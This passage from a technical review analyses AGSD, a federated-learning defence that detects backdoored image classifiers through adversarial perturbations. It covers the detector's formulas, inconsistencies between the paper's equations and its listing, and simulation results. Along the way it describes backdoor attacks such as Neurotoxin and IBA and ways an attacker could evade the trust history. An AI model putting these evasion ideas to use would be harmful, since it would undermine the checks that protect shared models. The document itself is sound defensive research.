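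*Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to recognise backdoored models by their universal perturbations. The experiments used 900 models for handwritten digits and two public collections of traffic-sign classifiers, with 200 and 1,000 models. The network classified between 92% and 94% of the models correctly, compared with 68% to 77% for Neural Cleanse. This shows that a backdoor affects the perturbations, but it is weaker evidence for bias or overconfidence, because a trained detector can use any difference it finds. The detector also needs hundreds of example models with known backdoors, which a federated server is unlikely to have.

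One part of *Cassandra* is closer to AGSD. To find the target class, Zhang and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations towards each class in turn and divided their size by their success rate. They suspected the class with an unusually low ratio. Without other information, this gave the right answer for 70% to 76% of the models, depending on the collection. When the group already knew which models had a backdoor and used that information, the figure rose to between 92% and 99%. FGSM seems to be better at finding the target class of a known backdoor than at detecting whether a model has one.

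### Transfer from one image to another

A perturbation can transfer between images as well as between models. It does so when a change computed for one image also misleads the same model when added to another. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) built a detector on this kind of transfer, aiming to cover models with only two classes, where Neural Cleanse has too few classes to identify an outlier.

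Take two random images $X$ and $Y$ of the same class. For $X$, consider all perturbations that change the model's answer and are at most $\epsilon$ longer than the shortest one that does. The transferable set $T(X)$ contains every image of that class whose answer at least one of these perturbations also changes. The expected transferability is the probability that $Y$ belongs to this set:

$$\mathrm{ET} = P\big(Y \in T(X)\big)$$

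The detector reports a backdoor if ET is greater than ½. The reason for this threshold is a short calculation. Because $X$ and $Y$ are drawn in the same way, transfer from $X$ to $Y$ is exactly as likely as transfer from $Y$ to $X$, and each has probability ET. Adding the two probabilities counts the cases where both happen twice. So $2\,\mathrm{ET}$ equals the probability of transfer in at least one direction plus the probability of transfer in both, which gives

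$$\mathrm{ET} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

ET therefore exceeds ½ exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than no transfer. Xiang and colleagues expect no transfer to be more common in a clean model, because a single change that makes the model misclassify two images usually has to be larger than a change tailored to one. They checked this on 50 pairs of images for each of six clean models, and it held for most pairs. In a backdoored model, a small trigger works on both images, so transfer in both directions should be more common. They proved that ET is then exactly 1, but only for triggers no longer than $\epsilon$, which is normally small. For larger triggers, the evidence for the ½ threshold is mainly experimental.

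To estimate ET, the detector finds a perturbation for each of 20 clean images per class and adds it to the other 19. It repeats this search from new random starting points until no further images change class. If 15 of the 19 change on average, ET is about 0.79. The main experiment used two-class problems drawn from six image datasets. When the trigger was a faint pattern added to the image, the method fully detected the attack in 136 of 145 models and raised no false alarms on 145 clean ones. A version for patch triggers succeeded on 103 of 105 attacked models but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean models.

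These results support the idea of a shortcut that many images share, but they don't show that a server can find it by transferring perturbations between models. Xiang and colleagues, Mu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all computed their perturbations on the model they were examining. AGSD moves perturbations from the provisional aggregate to the clients' models, but never from one image to another.

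### Clean models with a favoured class

A test based on uniform predictions also requires clean models' predictions to vary. Mu and colleagues found that they did on CIFAR-10, but Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 31 of the 85 clean models that Wang and colleagues tested, which means that one class looked unusually easy to reach in more than a third of them. These false alarms may partly reflect the method's unreliable search for small patches, but some classes are probably easier to reach than others even without an attack.

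Skewed data should make this worse. The honest client with only 3s and 8s has a model biased towards those digits, so it could respond to perturbed images much like a model with a backdoor whose target class is 3. There is little evidence from single models on how strong this effect is. In AGSD's federated simulations, strongly skewed data sharply reduced the global model's accuracy, as one would expect if the server had trouble recognising honest clients.

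### Backdoors that show little bias

Weak backdoors are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training images and measured how well their detectors separated backdoored from clean models. AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the results for a version of the detector that needs no clean images.

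| Poisoned share | Attack success rate | AUC, a few clean images | AUC, no clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Ali and colleagues make a similar argument against such detectors. In federated learning a backdoor grows gradually, so a detector that needs a strong backdoor will accept many malicious updates before the backdoor is strong enough to detect. But their graphs show the symptoms becoming fainter as the attack gets weaker, and AGSD faces the same difficulty in early rounds. AGSD compares clients with one another instead of applying a fixed threshold, which is an advantage only if the remaining difference between malicious and honest clients is larger than the variation among honest clients.

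A backdoor can also be strong without making the model's predictions uniform. Mu and colleagues tested "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger shifts each class to the next, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. The model mostly classified perturbed images by the same rule. This is a clear bias, but if the server's held-out set contains equal numbers of each class, the predictions will be spread over all the classes, much as in a clean model, and their standard deviation will not reveal the backdoor.

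An attacker who plants several backdoors with different target classes should get some of the same protection. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect less overconfidence when an attacker trains on soft labels, which give the target class a moderate probability instead of 100%. AGSD mostly withstood both attacks in their federated simulations, but it also groups clients by their updates and keeps a record of each client, so its success doesn't show that the symptoms were still present. Expected transferability handles several targets better because it examines each class separately. Xiang and colleagues tested ten-class and 100-class models with three backdoors each, and the highest value for any class in each model was between 0.77 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 in clean models. Each figure comes from a single model.

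Trigger inversion works poorly when the trigger varies from image to image. When Mu and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to remove backdoors from CIFAR-10 models, it cut the success rate of a fixed patch from 100% to 0.8% but left WaNet at 99.5%, because WaNet has no single patch to recover. Untargeted perturbations did much better on WaNet, which showed the clearest bias that Mu and colleagues report. Image-specific triggers are therefore a weaker objection to AGSD than to Neural Cleanse.

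All of these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and they used mostly small images and familiar attacks. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and almost none against an attacker who knew the defence. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments with representative defences, some on the full ImageNet dataset. The defences performed substantially worse on harder data and against stealthier attacks. The review covers backdoor defences in general, but the experiments on adversarial bias are just as narrow.

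### The assumption behind the test

A better statistic cannot solve some of these difficulties. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a backdoor can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat. The hat works as a trigger, but a dataset could also contain cats in hats without any attack.

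An attacker may not even need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. In a federation, a client whose cat pictures happen to include hats could submit the same model as a client who added the hats on purpose, and examining the model could not then distinguish the two clients.

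Every defence therefore has to rely on some assumption. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, and majority-based defences rely on most of the sampled clients being honest. AGSD doesn't need an honest majority, but it does need perturbations computed on the provisional aggregate to push backdoored models towards one class more uniformly, or more confidently, than they push any honest client's model towards a class specific to that model.

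For centrally held data, Khaddaj and colleagues propose the related assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength by how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more such image is added to the training set. To estimate it for a red square on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned dataset. A federated server doesn't have the training data to make a similar estimate, so it has to infer a shortcut's strength from how each client's model classifies a few dozen perturbed images.

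## How the transfer-based detector works in one round

In each round, AGSD uses the perturbed images to decide which of two groups of clients may contribute to the new global model. Many earlier defences also group clients by the similarity of their updates, but they choose a group without testing how the models classify inputs. Some keep the group closest to the old global model. This slows training, because honest updates have to change the model, and Ali and colleagues note that an attacker can get around it by keeping its own updates close to the old model. Others keep the largest group, assuming that honest clients outnumber malicious ones in every round.

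### Rounds with a malicious majority

If 45 of 100 clients are malicious, honest clients are a majority of the federation but not of every random sample. When the server draws ten clients, the probability that exactly $k$ of them are malicious is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{45}{k}\binom{55}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose $k$ malicious and $10-k$ honest clients, and the denominator counts all possible samples, about 17.3 trillion. For $k=6$ this gives 8,145,060 × 341,055 / 17.3 trillion, or 16.0%. The probability is 6.9% for seven malicious clients, 1.8% for eight, and 0.3% for nine or ten combined. Malicious clients are therefore a strict majority in about 25% of rounds. Five-to-five ties occur in nearly as many rounds, so malicious clients make up at least half of the sample in about 50% of rounds.

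AGSD's tests on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 ran for up to 500 rounds, and malicious clients would outnumber honest ones in about 125 of them. Ali and colleagues show a simulation in which the attack success rate rises gradually and jumps in rounds with a malicious majority.

The problem depends heavily on the attacker's share of clients. With 25 malicious clients in the federation, they form a strict majority in 1.4% of rounds. With ten, the share that Dao and colleagues assume, this happens about once in 31,000 rounds. At that share, sampling alone will rarely cause a majority-based defence to fail, although the defence can still group the clients wrongly.

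### Rescaling and averaging the updates

The server first gives all updates the same length. If $\Delta_i$ is the update of client $i$ and $m$ is the median length of the round's updates, the rescaled update is

$$\Delta_i^{s} = \frac{m}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose four updates have lengths of 2, 2, 3 and 20. The server scales them all to the median length, 2.5, so the longest shrinks to an eighth of its size and a malicious client gains nothing by enlarging its update. The server also stretches short updates, which amplifies the influence of a client whose training barely changed the model. Using the median prevents a few extreme updates from setting the common length, but an attacker who controls six of the ten clients in a round can still set it.

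The server then averages the $c$ rescaled updates and adds the result to the old global model $w_t$. This gives the provisional aggregate:

$$a_t = w_t + \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\Delta_i^{s}$$

No client has been rejected yet, so $a_t$ may contain the backdoor. This could help the test, since perturbations in the experiments by Mu and colleagues tended to reach the target class when they were computed on a backdoored model. But if only one client in ten is malicious, its update has a weight of one tenth in the aggregate, and a new backdoor may be too weak there to push the perturbations toward the target class.

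### Sorting the clients into two clusters

The server next measures how similar the clients are to one another. For every pair of clients it adds two cosine similarities:

$$s_{ij} = \cos\!\left(\Delta_i^{s},\, \Delta_j^{s}\right) + \cos\!\left(\Delta_i^{s} - \bar\Delta,\; \Delta_j^{s} - \bar\Delta\right)$$

Here $\bar\Delta = a_t - w_t$ is the average rescaled update. The first cosine compares how the two clients changed the old global model. The second compares how they differ from the provisional aggregate, so it leaves out the changes all clients share.

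For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, two honest clients each submit the update (10, 1) and two malicious clients each submit (10, −1). The cosine between an honest and a malicious update is 0.98, so the first term barely separates the two groups. The average update is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) for the honest clients and (0, −1) for the malicious ones, with a cosine of −1. Adding the two cosines gives a total similarity of 2 between clients of the same type and −0.02 between an honest and a malicious client.

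Ali and colleagues added the second term because some attackers train their models to stay close to a clean one, which can defeat clustering that uses only the first term. But subtracting the average magnifies every difference between clients, including harmless ones. If the second parameter reflected the mix of digits in the clients' data, the same calculation would separate honest clients into two groups just as sharply.

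AGSD then applies spectral clustering, which treats the clients as a network with links of strength $s_{ij}$ and divides it where the links are weak. The standard algorithm assumes no negative strengths, but $s_{ij}$ can range from −2 to 2, and the paper does not explain how to make it non-negative.

By default, the server always splits the clients into two clusters and discards one. In a round without malicious clients, it therefore discards honest ones. If all ten clients in a round are malicious, it still selects a malicious cluster and cannot protect the model. With 45 malicious clients among 100, this happens in only about 0.02% of rounds, but with 85 it would happen in 18%.

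### Perturbing the held-out images

To choose between the clusters, the server perturbs the $N$ images in its held-out set, typically 50. It uses FGSM on the provisional aggregate, but with a different loss from the usual one. In outline, the server looks for perturbations $r_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-J(a_t,\, x_j + r_j,\, y_j) \;+\; \big\lVert f_a(x_j + r_j) - \bar f_a\big\rVert\Big]$$

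where $f_a$ is the aggregate's vector of class probabilities and $\bar f_a$ is the average of this vector over all the perturbed images. The first term rewards error, as in ordinary FGSM. The second rewards agreement, because it is smallest when the aggregate gives every image the same answer. A trigger also makes a backdoored model classify different images alike, which is why Ali and colleagues expect the second term to make the perturbations especially effective against backdoored models.

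The agreement term may do less than Ali and colleagues intend. FGSM computes its gradient only once, before any image has changed, when a reasonably accurate aggregate still classifies most of the images correctly. If the images come from many classes, their average output is spread across those classes. Moving an image's output towards this average mainly lowers the probability of the correct class, which the error term already does. With several steps, one class could become more probable on average, and later steps could then move the other images' outputs towards it, but a single step doesn't allow this. The agreement term should matter more once the aggregate already favours the target class. Ali and colleagues report no test without the term, so its contribution is unknown.

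They also don't state the perturbation size $\varepsilon$, which could affect both of the symptoms that AGSD measures.

The paper also does not specify how to label images from outside the training task. The error term needs a correct class $y_j$ for each image, but if the server uses CIFAR-10 animals to test a traffic-sign classifier, for example, none of the 43 signs is a correct label for a frog. The server could use the aggregate's own prediction as the label.

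Once it has the perturbed images, the server runs every client's model on them. With ten clients and 50 images, perturbing and testing the images takes 50 gradient computations on the aggregate and 500 ordinary classifications. Attacking each client's model directly would take 500 gradient computations. The total computation falls less than tenfold, because computing a gradient typically takes only a few times as much computation as classifying an image.

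### Scoring each client

The server now computes two numbers for each client. One is the consistency measure $\sigma_i$, which is meant to detect adversarial bias. The server records the class that the client's model predicts for each perturbed image as a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other, then takes the standard deviation of each entry over the images. If the model assigns a share $p_k$ of the images to class $k$, the standard deviation for that class is $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$.

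This gives one number per class, and the paper does not explain how to reduce them to a single score. Averaging is a natural choice:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

With $K = 10$ classes, a model that assigns five of the 50 images to each class has a $\sigma$ of 0.30, the highest possible value. A model that assigns 48 images to one class and two to another has a $\sigma$ of 0.04, and a model that assigns all 50 to one class has a $\sigma$ of 0. A low value is suspicious because it means the model assigns most of the images to one or a few classes.

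The order of the calculation matters. If the server took a single standard deviation over all of a model's zeros and ones, every model would get 0.30, because exactly one entry in ten is always a 1.

Skewed data can also lower $\sigma$. If the honest client with only 3s and 8s split the perturbed images evenly between those two digits, its $\sigma$ would be 0.10, closer to the 0.04 in the example than to the $\sigma$ of a model with evenly spread predictions.

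The confidence measure $\eta_i$ is the largest entry of the average output vector. It also rises when a model's predictions for different images become more alike. If the model is completely certain of every prediction, $\eta$ is the share of images in its most common class (0.96 for 48 images out of 50) and adds little to $\sigma$. The two differ more when the model gives moderate probabilities, because $\sigma$ depends only on the most probable class for each image.

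AGSD combines the measures in the trust index:

$$\gamma_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\sigma)_i - e^{-W}\,\mathrm{softmax}(\eta)_i$$

The softmax function turns the values of all clients into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each $e^{\sigma_i}$ by the sum of $e^{\sigma_j}$ over all clients. A client with varied predictions gets a higher trust index, and a client with a high $\eta$ gets a lower one. The factor $e^{-W}$ sets the weight of confidence, where

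$$W = \frac{\max - \min}{\mathrm{mean} - \min}$$

and the maximum, minimum and mean are those of the clients' softmax values for $\sigma$.

$W$ is at least 1 whenever it is defined, because the maximum is never below the mean. If all the $\sigma$ values are equal, $W$ is 0/0. With ten clients it lies between 1.11 and 10, so the weight of confidence never exceeds 0.33. This contradicts the explanation by Ali and colleagues that $W$ approaches 0 when the $\sigma$ values are similar, so that the server relies more on confidence when consistency does not distinguish the clients.

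Nor does $W$ measure how far apart the clients are. If every difference from the minimum shrinks by half, the numerator and denominator both halve and $W$ stays the same. Suppose the clients form two groups, with $h$ of the $c$ clients sharing a high $\sigma$ and the rest sharing a low one. Then the mean is $h/c$ of the way from the minimum to the maximum, and

$$W = \frac{c}{h}$$

If the high group consists of the honest clients, $W$ depends on how many of them there are. Confidence has a weight of 0.33 with nine honest clients out of ten, 0.08 with four, and 0.007 with two. Confidence therefore counts least in rounds with a large malicious majority, where AGSD relies almost entirely on the variety of the predictions.

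### A round with four clients

Suppose a round has four clients and ten classes. Clients 1 and 2 are honest, and their predictions on the perturbed images are spread over the classes. Clients 3 and 4 are malicious, and each assigns 48 of the 50 images to the target class. The values of $\sigma$ and $\eta$ below are invented, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Client | $\sigma$ | softmax($\sigma$) | $\eta$ | softmax($\eta$) | Trust index $\gamma$ | Change in trust history |
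|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | 0.30 | 0.283 | 0.15 | 0.162 | 0.262 | +1.00 |
| 2, honest | 0.28 | 0.278 | 0.18 | 0.167 | 0.256 | +0.98 |
| 3, malicious | 0.04 | 0.218 | 0.90 | 0.344 | 0.174 | −0.34 |
| 4, malicious | 0.05 | 0.221 | 0.85 | 0.327 | 0.179 | −0.32 |

The mean of the four softmax values for $\sigma$ is 0.25, so

$$W = \frac{0.2833 - 0.2184}{0.25 - 0.2184} \approx 2.05$$

and the weight of confidence is $e^{-2.05}$, or about 0.128. For client 1 this gives 0.283 − 0.128 × 0.162 = 0.262, and for client 3 it gives 0.218 − 0.128 × 0.344 = 0.174. About three-quarters of the gap between them comes from $\sigma$ and the rest from $\eta$.

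If the clustering separates the honest clients from the malicious ones, the average trust index is 0.259 for the honest cluster and 0.177 for the malicious one. The server selects the cluster with the higher average regardless of size, so it can select two honest clients over eight malicious ones.

The softmax compresses the differences between clients. Client 1 has a $\sigma$ more than seven times that of client 3, but its softmax value is only about 30% higher. The compression is stronger with more classes. For the 43 classes of GTSRB, the average standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.15, so the largest softmax value for $\sigma$ is at most 16% above the smallest. The compression does not affect the selection if the honest cluster still has the higher average, but it reduces the penalties in the trust history.

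Bad clustering can make the server reject a client with a good score. If the server had grouped client 1 with client 3 and client 2 with client 4, the averages would be 0.2184 for the first pair and 0.2175 for the second, so the server would select clients 1 and 3 by a negligible margin. It would reject the honest client 2, which has the second-highest trust index, and could exclude the malicious client 3 only on the basis of its behaviour in earlier rounds.

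### The trust history

For this reason the server also keeps a running score for each client, the trust history $\phi_i$. A client in the selected cluster may contribute to the new global model only if its $\phi_i$ is greater than 0. After the server has applied this filter, it updates the histories:

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\phi_i + \dfrac{\gamma_i}{\max\gamma} & \text{if the server selected the client's cluster}\\[2ex] \phi_i - \left(1-\dfrac{\gamma_i}{\max\gamma}\right) & \text{if it rejected the cluster}\end{cases}$$

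In the example, the highest trust index is 0.262. Client 2 has an index 98% as high and gains 0.98, while client 3 has one 66% as high and loses 0.34.

The small penalty protects honest clients. In a round with no attack, the clients' trust indices should be close together, so an honest client in the rejected cluster loses little. For example, if its trust index is 97% of the highest, it loses 0.03, and one accepted round makes up for more than 30 such losses.

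The same rule is lenient towards attackers, since one accepted round with a top score offsets about three rejections at 0.34. Suppose a malicious client submits honest updates for the first 30 rounds. The server samples each client about once in ten rounds, so this client takes part about three times and can gain up to three points. If it then submits backdoored updates and loses 0.34 each time, it would take nine rejections, or about 90 rounds, to fall below zero. Until then, only the choice of cluster keeps its updates out of the global model.

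How a history develops in the long run depends on two numbers. Let $\rho$ be the client's usual share of the highest trust index, and $q$ the fraction of its rounds in which the server selects its cluster. If $\rho$ stays about the same, the average change per round is

$$q\rho - (1-q)(1-\rho) = q + \rho - 1$$

With $\rho = 0.66$, a malicious client's history rises if the server selects its cluster in more than 34% of its rounds. For an honest client with $\rho = 0.98$, the threshold is only 2%. The history therefore separates malicious from honest clients well if cluster selection is usually right, but it cannot correct a selection that is often wrong. When the malicious cluster has the higher average, its members gain points and the honest clients in the other cluster lose some.

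AGSD's filter either admits a client or excludes it completely. A client with a history of −0.1 has no influence, while a client at +0.1 passes as easily as one at +20. FLTrust, another defence, instead weights each update by its similarity to one that the server trusts. In the experiments of *Federated Art Chase* (2026), FLTrust gave all ten clients a positive score in every round, so malicious clients had less influence but were never excluded.

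### Where the printed formulas disagree

The paper describes AGSD in equations and in a step-by-step listing, and the two do not always match. One mismatch is clearly a misprint, because the equation for choosing a cluster has "argmin" for both the selected and the rejected cluster, which would make them the same. In both the text and the listing, the server selects the cluster with the highest average trust index.

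A more serious error in the listing is a wrong sign, which multiplies confidence by $e^{W}$ instead of $e^{-W}$. In the four-client example the factor would be 7.8 instead of 0.128, and the trust indices would be −0.98, −1.03, −2.46 and −2.33. The honest cluster would still have the higher average, so the server would select the right clients in this round. But the update to the trust history would divide by a negative maximum. As a result, the rejected malicious clients would gain 1.51 and 1.37, more than the honest clients' 1.00 and 1.04.

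The missing rule for reducing $\sigma$ to one number can also affect how lenient the trust histories are. The example assumes that the server averages the standard deviations of the ten classes. If the server added them instead, every $\sigma$ would be ten times larger, and the softmax would separate the clients much more sharply. Clients 3 and 4 would then lose 1.00 and 0.99 instead of 0.34 and 0.32, so one accepted round would offset about one rejection instead of three.

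The equations and the listing also use different source models for the perturbations. In the equations, the server attacks the provisional aggregate built from rescaled updates, while in the listing it attacks a plain average of the submitted models. The difference is small if the updates have similar lengths. But if one client enlarges its update tenfold, the plain average moves strongly towards that client's model, and the perturbations become almost a direct attack on it. This might expose a careless attacker, but it would also give a careful one some control over the test.

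The equation and the listing also differ in the final averaging step. The equation rescales the models that pass the trust filter to a common length, adds them up, and divides by the number of clients in the selected cluster. If the cluster has five clients and the filter removes one, the server adds four models and divides by five, which makes every parameter about 20% too small. The listing averages the remaining updates and adds the result to the old global model. This avoids the shrinkage, but it does not rescale the updates again, so an enlarged malicious update that passed both the cluster selection and the filter would enter the average at full size.

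In the listing, both averages also include random noise. Ali and colleagues say this "noisy aggregation" limits the damage when a malicious update gets through. But the noise in each parameter is 100,000 times smaller than the typical variation within an update, so it is probably too small to weaken a backdoor noticeably.

The paper never gives the starting value of the trust history. It cannot be zero if only clients with $\phi_i > 0$ pass, because the server updates the histories after filtering and would exclude everyone in the first round. In later rounds, a client could contribute only if the server had already sampled it and selected its cluster. According to one caption, the server excludes only clients with a negative history, so new clients could start at zero. A small positive starting value would also work. A large one would give malicious clients as much trust at the start as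 a long period of good behaviour.

*Artifacts*, a list kept by the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC), where the paper appeared, links to a public code repository for AGSD and gives it the "Code Reproduced" badge. The badge means that an independent party regenerated computational results with the original code. A simple programming failure is therefore unlikely to explain the published results, but the badge doesn't certify that the code follows the printed formulas. Anyone reimplementing AGSD from the paper alone would have to choose the sign of $W$, the reduction of $\sigma$, the source model and the starting history, and the result could behave quite differently from the version that Ali and colleagues tested.

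## Tests in simulated federated training

In simulations with evenly divided data, AGSD kept the success rate of four standard backdoor attacks below 10%. With strongly skewed data, it often failed to produce a usable model. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ali and colleagues, who developed the method.

### The simulated federation

The simulations used three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Ali and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on the other two. They divided each training set among 100 clients and sampled ten clients per round, for up to 200 rounds on MNIST and 500 on the others. Forty-five clients were malicious, and each added a trigger and a false label to a quarter of its images, so about 11% of all training images were poisoned. The server had 50 held-out images.

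Two of the attacks add a fixed pattern to the images, one visible and one nearly invisible. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. IBA, the "irreversible backdoor attack", uses adversarial perturbations to keep malicious models close to clean ones. Ali and colleagues compared AGSD with plain averaging and six defences: DP-SGD, multi-Krum, FoolsGold, DeepSight, Flame and MESAS. They ran AGSD both with held-out images from the training task (in-distribution) and with images from a different dataset (out-of-distribution).

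The server stopped training when test accuracy had not improved for a set number of rounds (the "patience"), then restored the parameters with the best accuracy. The patience was 50 rounds for MNIST, 150 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for GTSRB. For runs that stopped this way, the published figures describe the best round, which the server chose using the same images used to measure its accuracy.

### Results with evenly divided data

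The table shows a selection of the results. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, visible trigger | CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10, IBA | GTSRB, visible trigger | GTSRB, Neurotoxin | GTSRB, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 64 / 97 | 69 / 73 | 73 / 73 | 90 / 100 | 89 / 100 | 76 / 91 |
| Multi-Krum | 72 / 29 | 69 / 97 | 73 / 6 | 91 / 92 | 1 / 1 | 88 / 93 |
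| Flame | 71 / 89 | 43 / 90 | 73 / 42 | 51 / 46 | 89 / 100 | 87 / 99 |
| MESAS | 29 / 13 | 18 / 93 | 16 / 29 | 24 / 0 | 9 / 57 | 10 / 0 |
| AGSD, in-distribution | 71 / 6 | 71 / 5 | 70 / 9 | 91 / 5 | 89 / 0 | 88 / 0 |
| AGSD, out-of-distribution | 71 / 7 | 71 / 4 | 71 / 6 | 89 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 87 / 0 |

Across all four attacks, the attack success rate against AGSD was 2–9% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 70–71%, and 0–8% on GTSRB, with a clean accuracy of 87–91%. On MNIST it was 0%, while both fixed-pattern attacks and IBA succeeded 100% of the time against every other defence.

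A low attack success rate doesn't show that a defence is useful if the model no longer works. Under Neurotoxin, the traffic-sign model trained with multi-Krum had an attack success rate and a clean accuracy of 1% each, and that accuracy is worse than guessing among 43 classes. MESAS lost most of its accuracy in nearly all the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB runs with an attack. Ali and colleagues note that MESAS works well when honest clients always outnumber malicious ones, as they did in its original tests. With 45 malicious clients and random sampling, this condition fails in about half of all rounds, so the comparison disadvantages any defence that depends on it.

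Ali and colleagues call AGSD the only defence that resists IBA, which is true for MNIST and, among models that still worked, for GTSRB, but not for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, multi-Krum limited IBA to 6% with a clean accuracy of 73%, slightly better than either version of AGSD. Multi-Krum also limited the invisible trigger to 3%, but it let Neurotoxin reach 97%, whereas AGSD stopped every attack tested on that dataset.

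The paper gives no averages over repeated runs and no error ranges, and some of its differences look like chance. With DP-SGD, for instance, the traffic-sign model had a clean accuracy of 86% without an attack and 92% under the visible-trigger attack. Differences of a few points between defences are therefore not very informative, although chance could hardly explain a fall in attack success from 100% to 5%. Backdoor results can vary considerably between runs. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a comparison of defences for network intrusion detection, the attack success rate under plain averaging had a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 12 points over six runs.

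The tables also lack an attack success rate for clean models. IBA's trigger is partly an adversarial perturbation, so it may fool some clean models. Some of the 6–9% attack success rate that remained on CIFAR-10 may therefore not come from a backdoor.

### Fewer held-out images, more malicious clients

Ali and colleagues varied the held-out set from 10 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and AGSD resisted the visible trigger even with ten. They attribute this to the strength of the attack, since models with this backdoor assign almost all perturbed images to one class. Ten images are enough to detect such a strong bias, but they measure a weaker one much less precisely, because each prediction changes a class's share by ten percentage points.

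Out-of-distribution images worked about as well as in-distribution ones. For the traffic-sign models, the server again used CIFAR-10 photographs, although they are smaller than the traffic-sign images. The server therefore doesn't need in-distribution images, which removes a serious practical obstacle, at least when the clients' data is evenly divided.

Most other settings had little effect. The attack success rate stayed at 0% on GTSRB when the server sampled up to 40% of the clients, and when malicious clients multiplied their updates by up to five. Dividing the clients into as many as six clusters instead of two raised the rate only slightly, and only on CIFAR-10.

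The share of malicious clients mattered more. Ali and colleagues varied it from 1% to 85% with the visible trigger. Clean accuracy declined as the share grew, because AGSD had fewer honest clients to learn from. It dropped sharply in one run with 65% malicious clients, but not in several repetitions. Ali and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally becomes unstable at such high shares.

With AGSD, the attack success rate stayed under 15% even when 85% of clients were malicious. This is surprising because, in about 21% of the rounds a malicious client joins, all the other participants are malicious too. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye et al., 2025) notes that anomaly detection assumes there are benign clients to compare against, and in these rounds AGSD has none.

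Ali and colleagues explain that the trust history blocks most of the updates in these rounds, and a rough calculation supports them. In an all-malicious round, the trust indices should be similar. The selected clients then gain about one point each and the rejected ones lose almost nothing, for an average gain of half a point. If a malicious client loses 0.34 points in every other round, as in the earlier four-client example, its average change per round is

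$$0.21 \times 0.5 - 0.79 \times 0.34 \approx -0.16$$

Its history therefore still tends to fall below zero, and the filter excludes it even when the server selects its cluster.

### Skewed data

Ali and colleagues controlled the skew with a parameter $\alpha$, the fraction of a class's images that goes to a particular group of clients. A larger $\alpha$ means more skew, unlike the more common Dirichlet parameter, for which a larger value means less. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this type of division in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, with the other groups sharing the remaining images equally. With ten groups, $\alpha = 0.1$ would then give an even division. At $\alpha = 0.7$, one group would have 70% of a class's images and each of the others about 3%.

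The next table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate for the visible trigger on GTSRB, again in per cent.

| Defence | $\alpha$ = 0.1 | $\alpha$ = 0.3 | $\alpha$ = 0.5 | $\alpha$ = 0.7 | $\alpha$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 91 / 99 | 6 / 0 |
| Multi-Krum | 92 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 6 / 23 |
| Flame | 92 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 96 | 88 / 99 |
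| AGSD, in-distribution | 86 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 9 / 2 | 14 / 0 |
| AGSD, out-of-distribution | 86 / 0 | 88 / 3 | 37 / 0 | 54 / 45 | 7 / 0 |

Up to $\alpha = 0.5$, AGSD with in-distribution images stopped the backdoor but lost 5 to 7 points of accuracy. At 0.7, its accuracy fell to 9%, while the other three methods trained accurate but thoroughly backdoored models. With out-of-distribution images, AGSD already had trouble at 0.5. At 0.7, its accuracy was only 54% and the backdoor succeeded 45% of the time, the highest rate that Ali and colleagues recorded against AGSD. The results for $\alpha = 0.9$ are weaker evidence about AGSD in particular, because plain averaging failed there too.

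According to the paper's abstract, AGSD loses at most 5% accuracy. In the standard tests with evenly divided data, the lowest accuracy on GTSRB was 87% and the best without an attack was 93%, so the 5% figure fits only if it compares AGSD with other defences under the same attack. The figure does not cover the runs with skewed data, in which AGSD was 7 points behind plain averaging even at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 82 points behind at 0.7. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that skew reduces AGSD's accuracy more than that of other defences.

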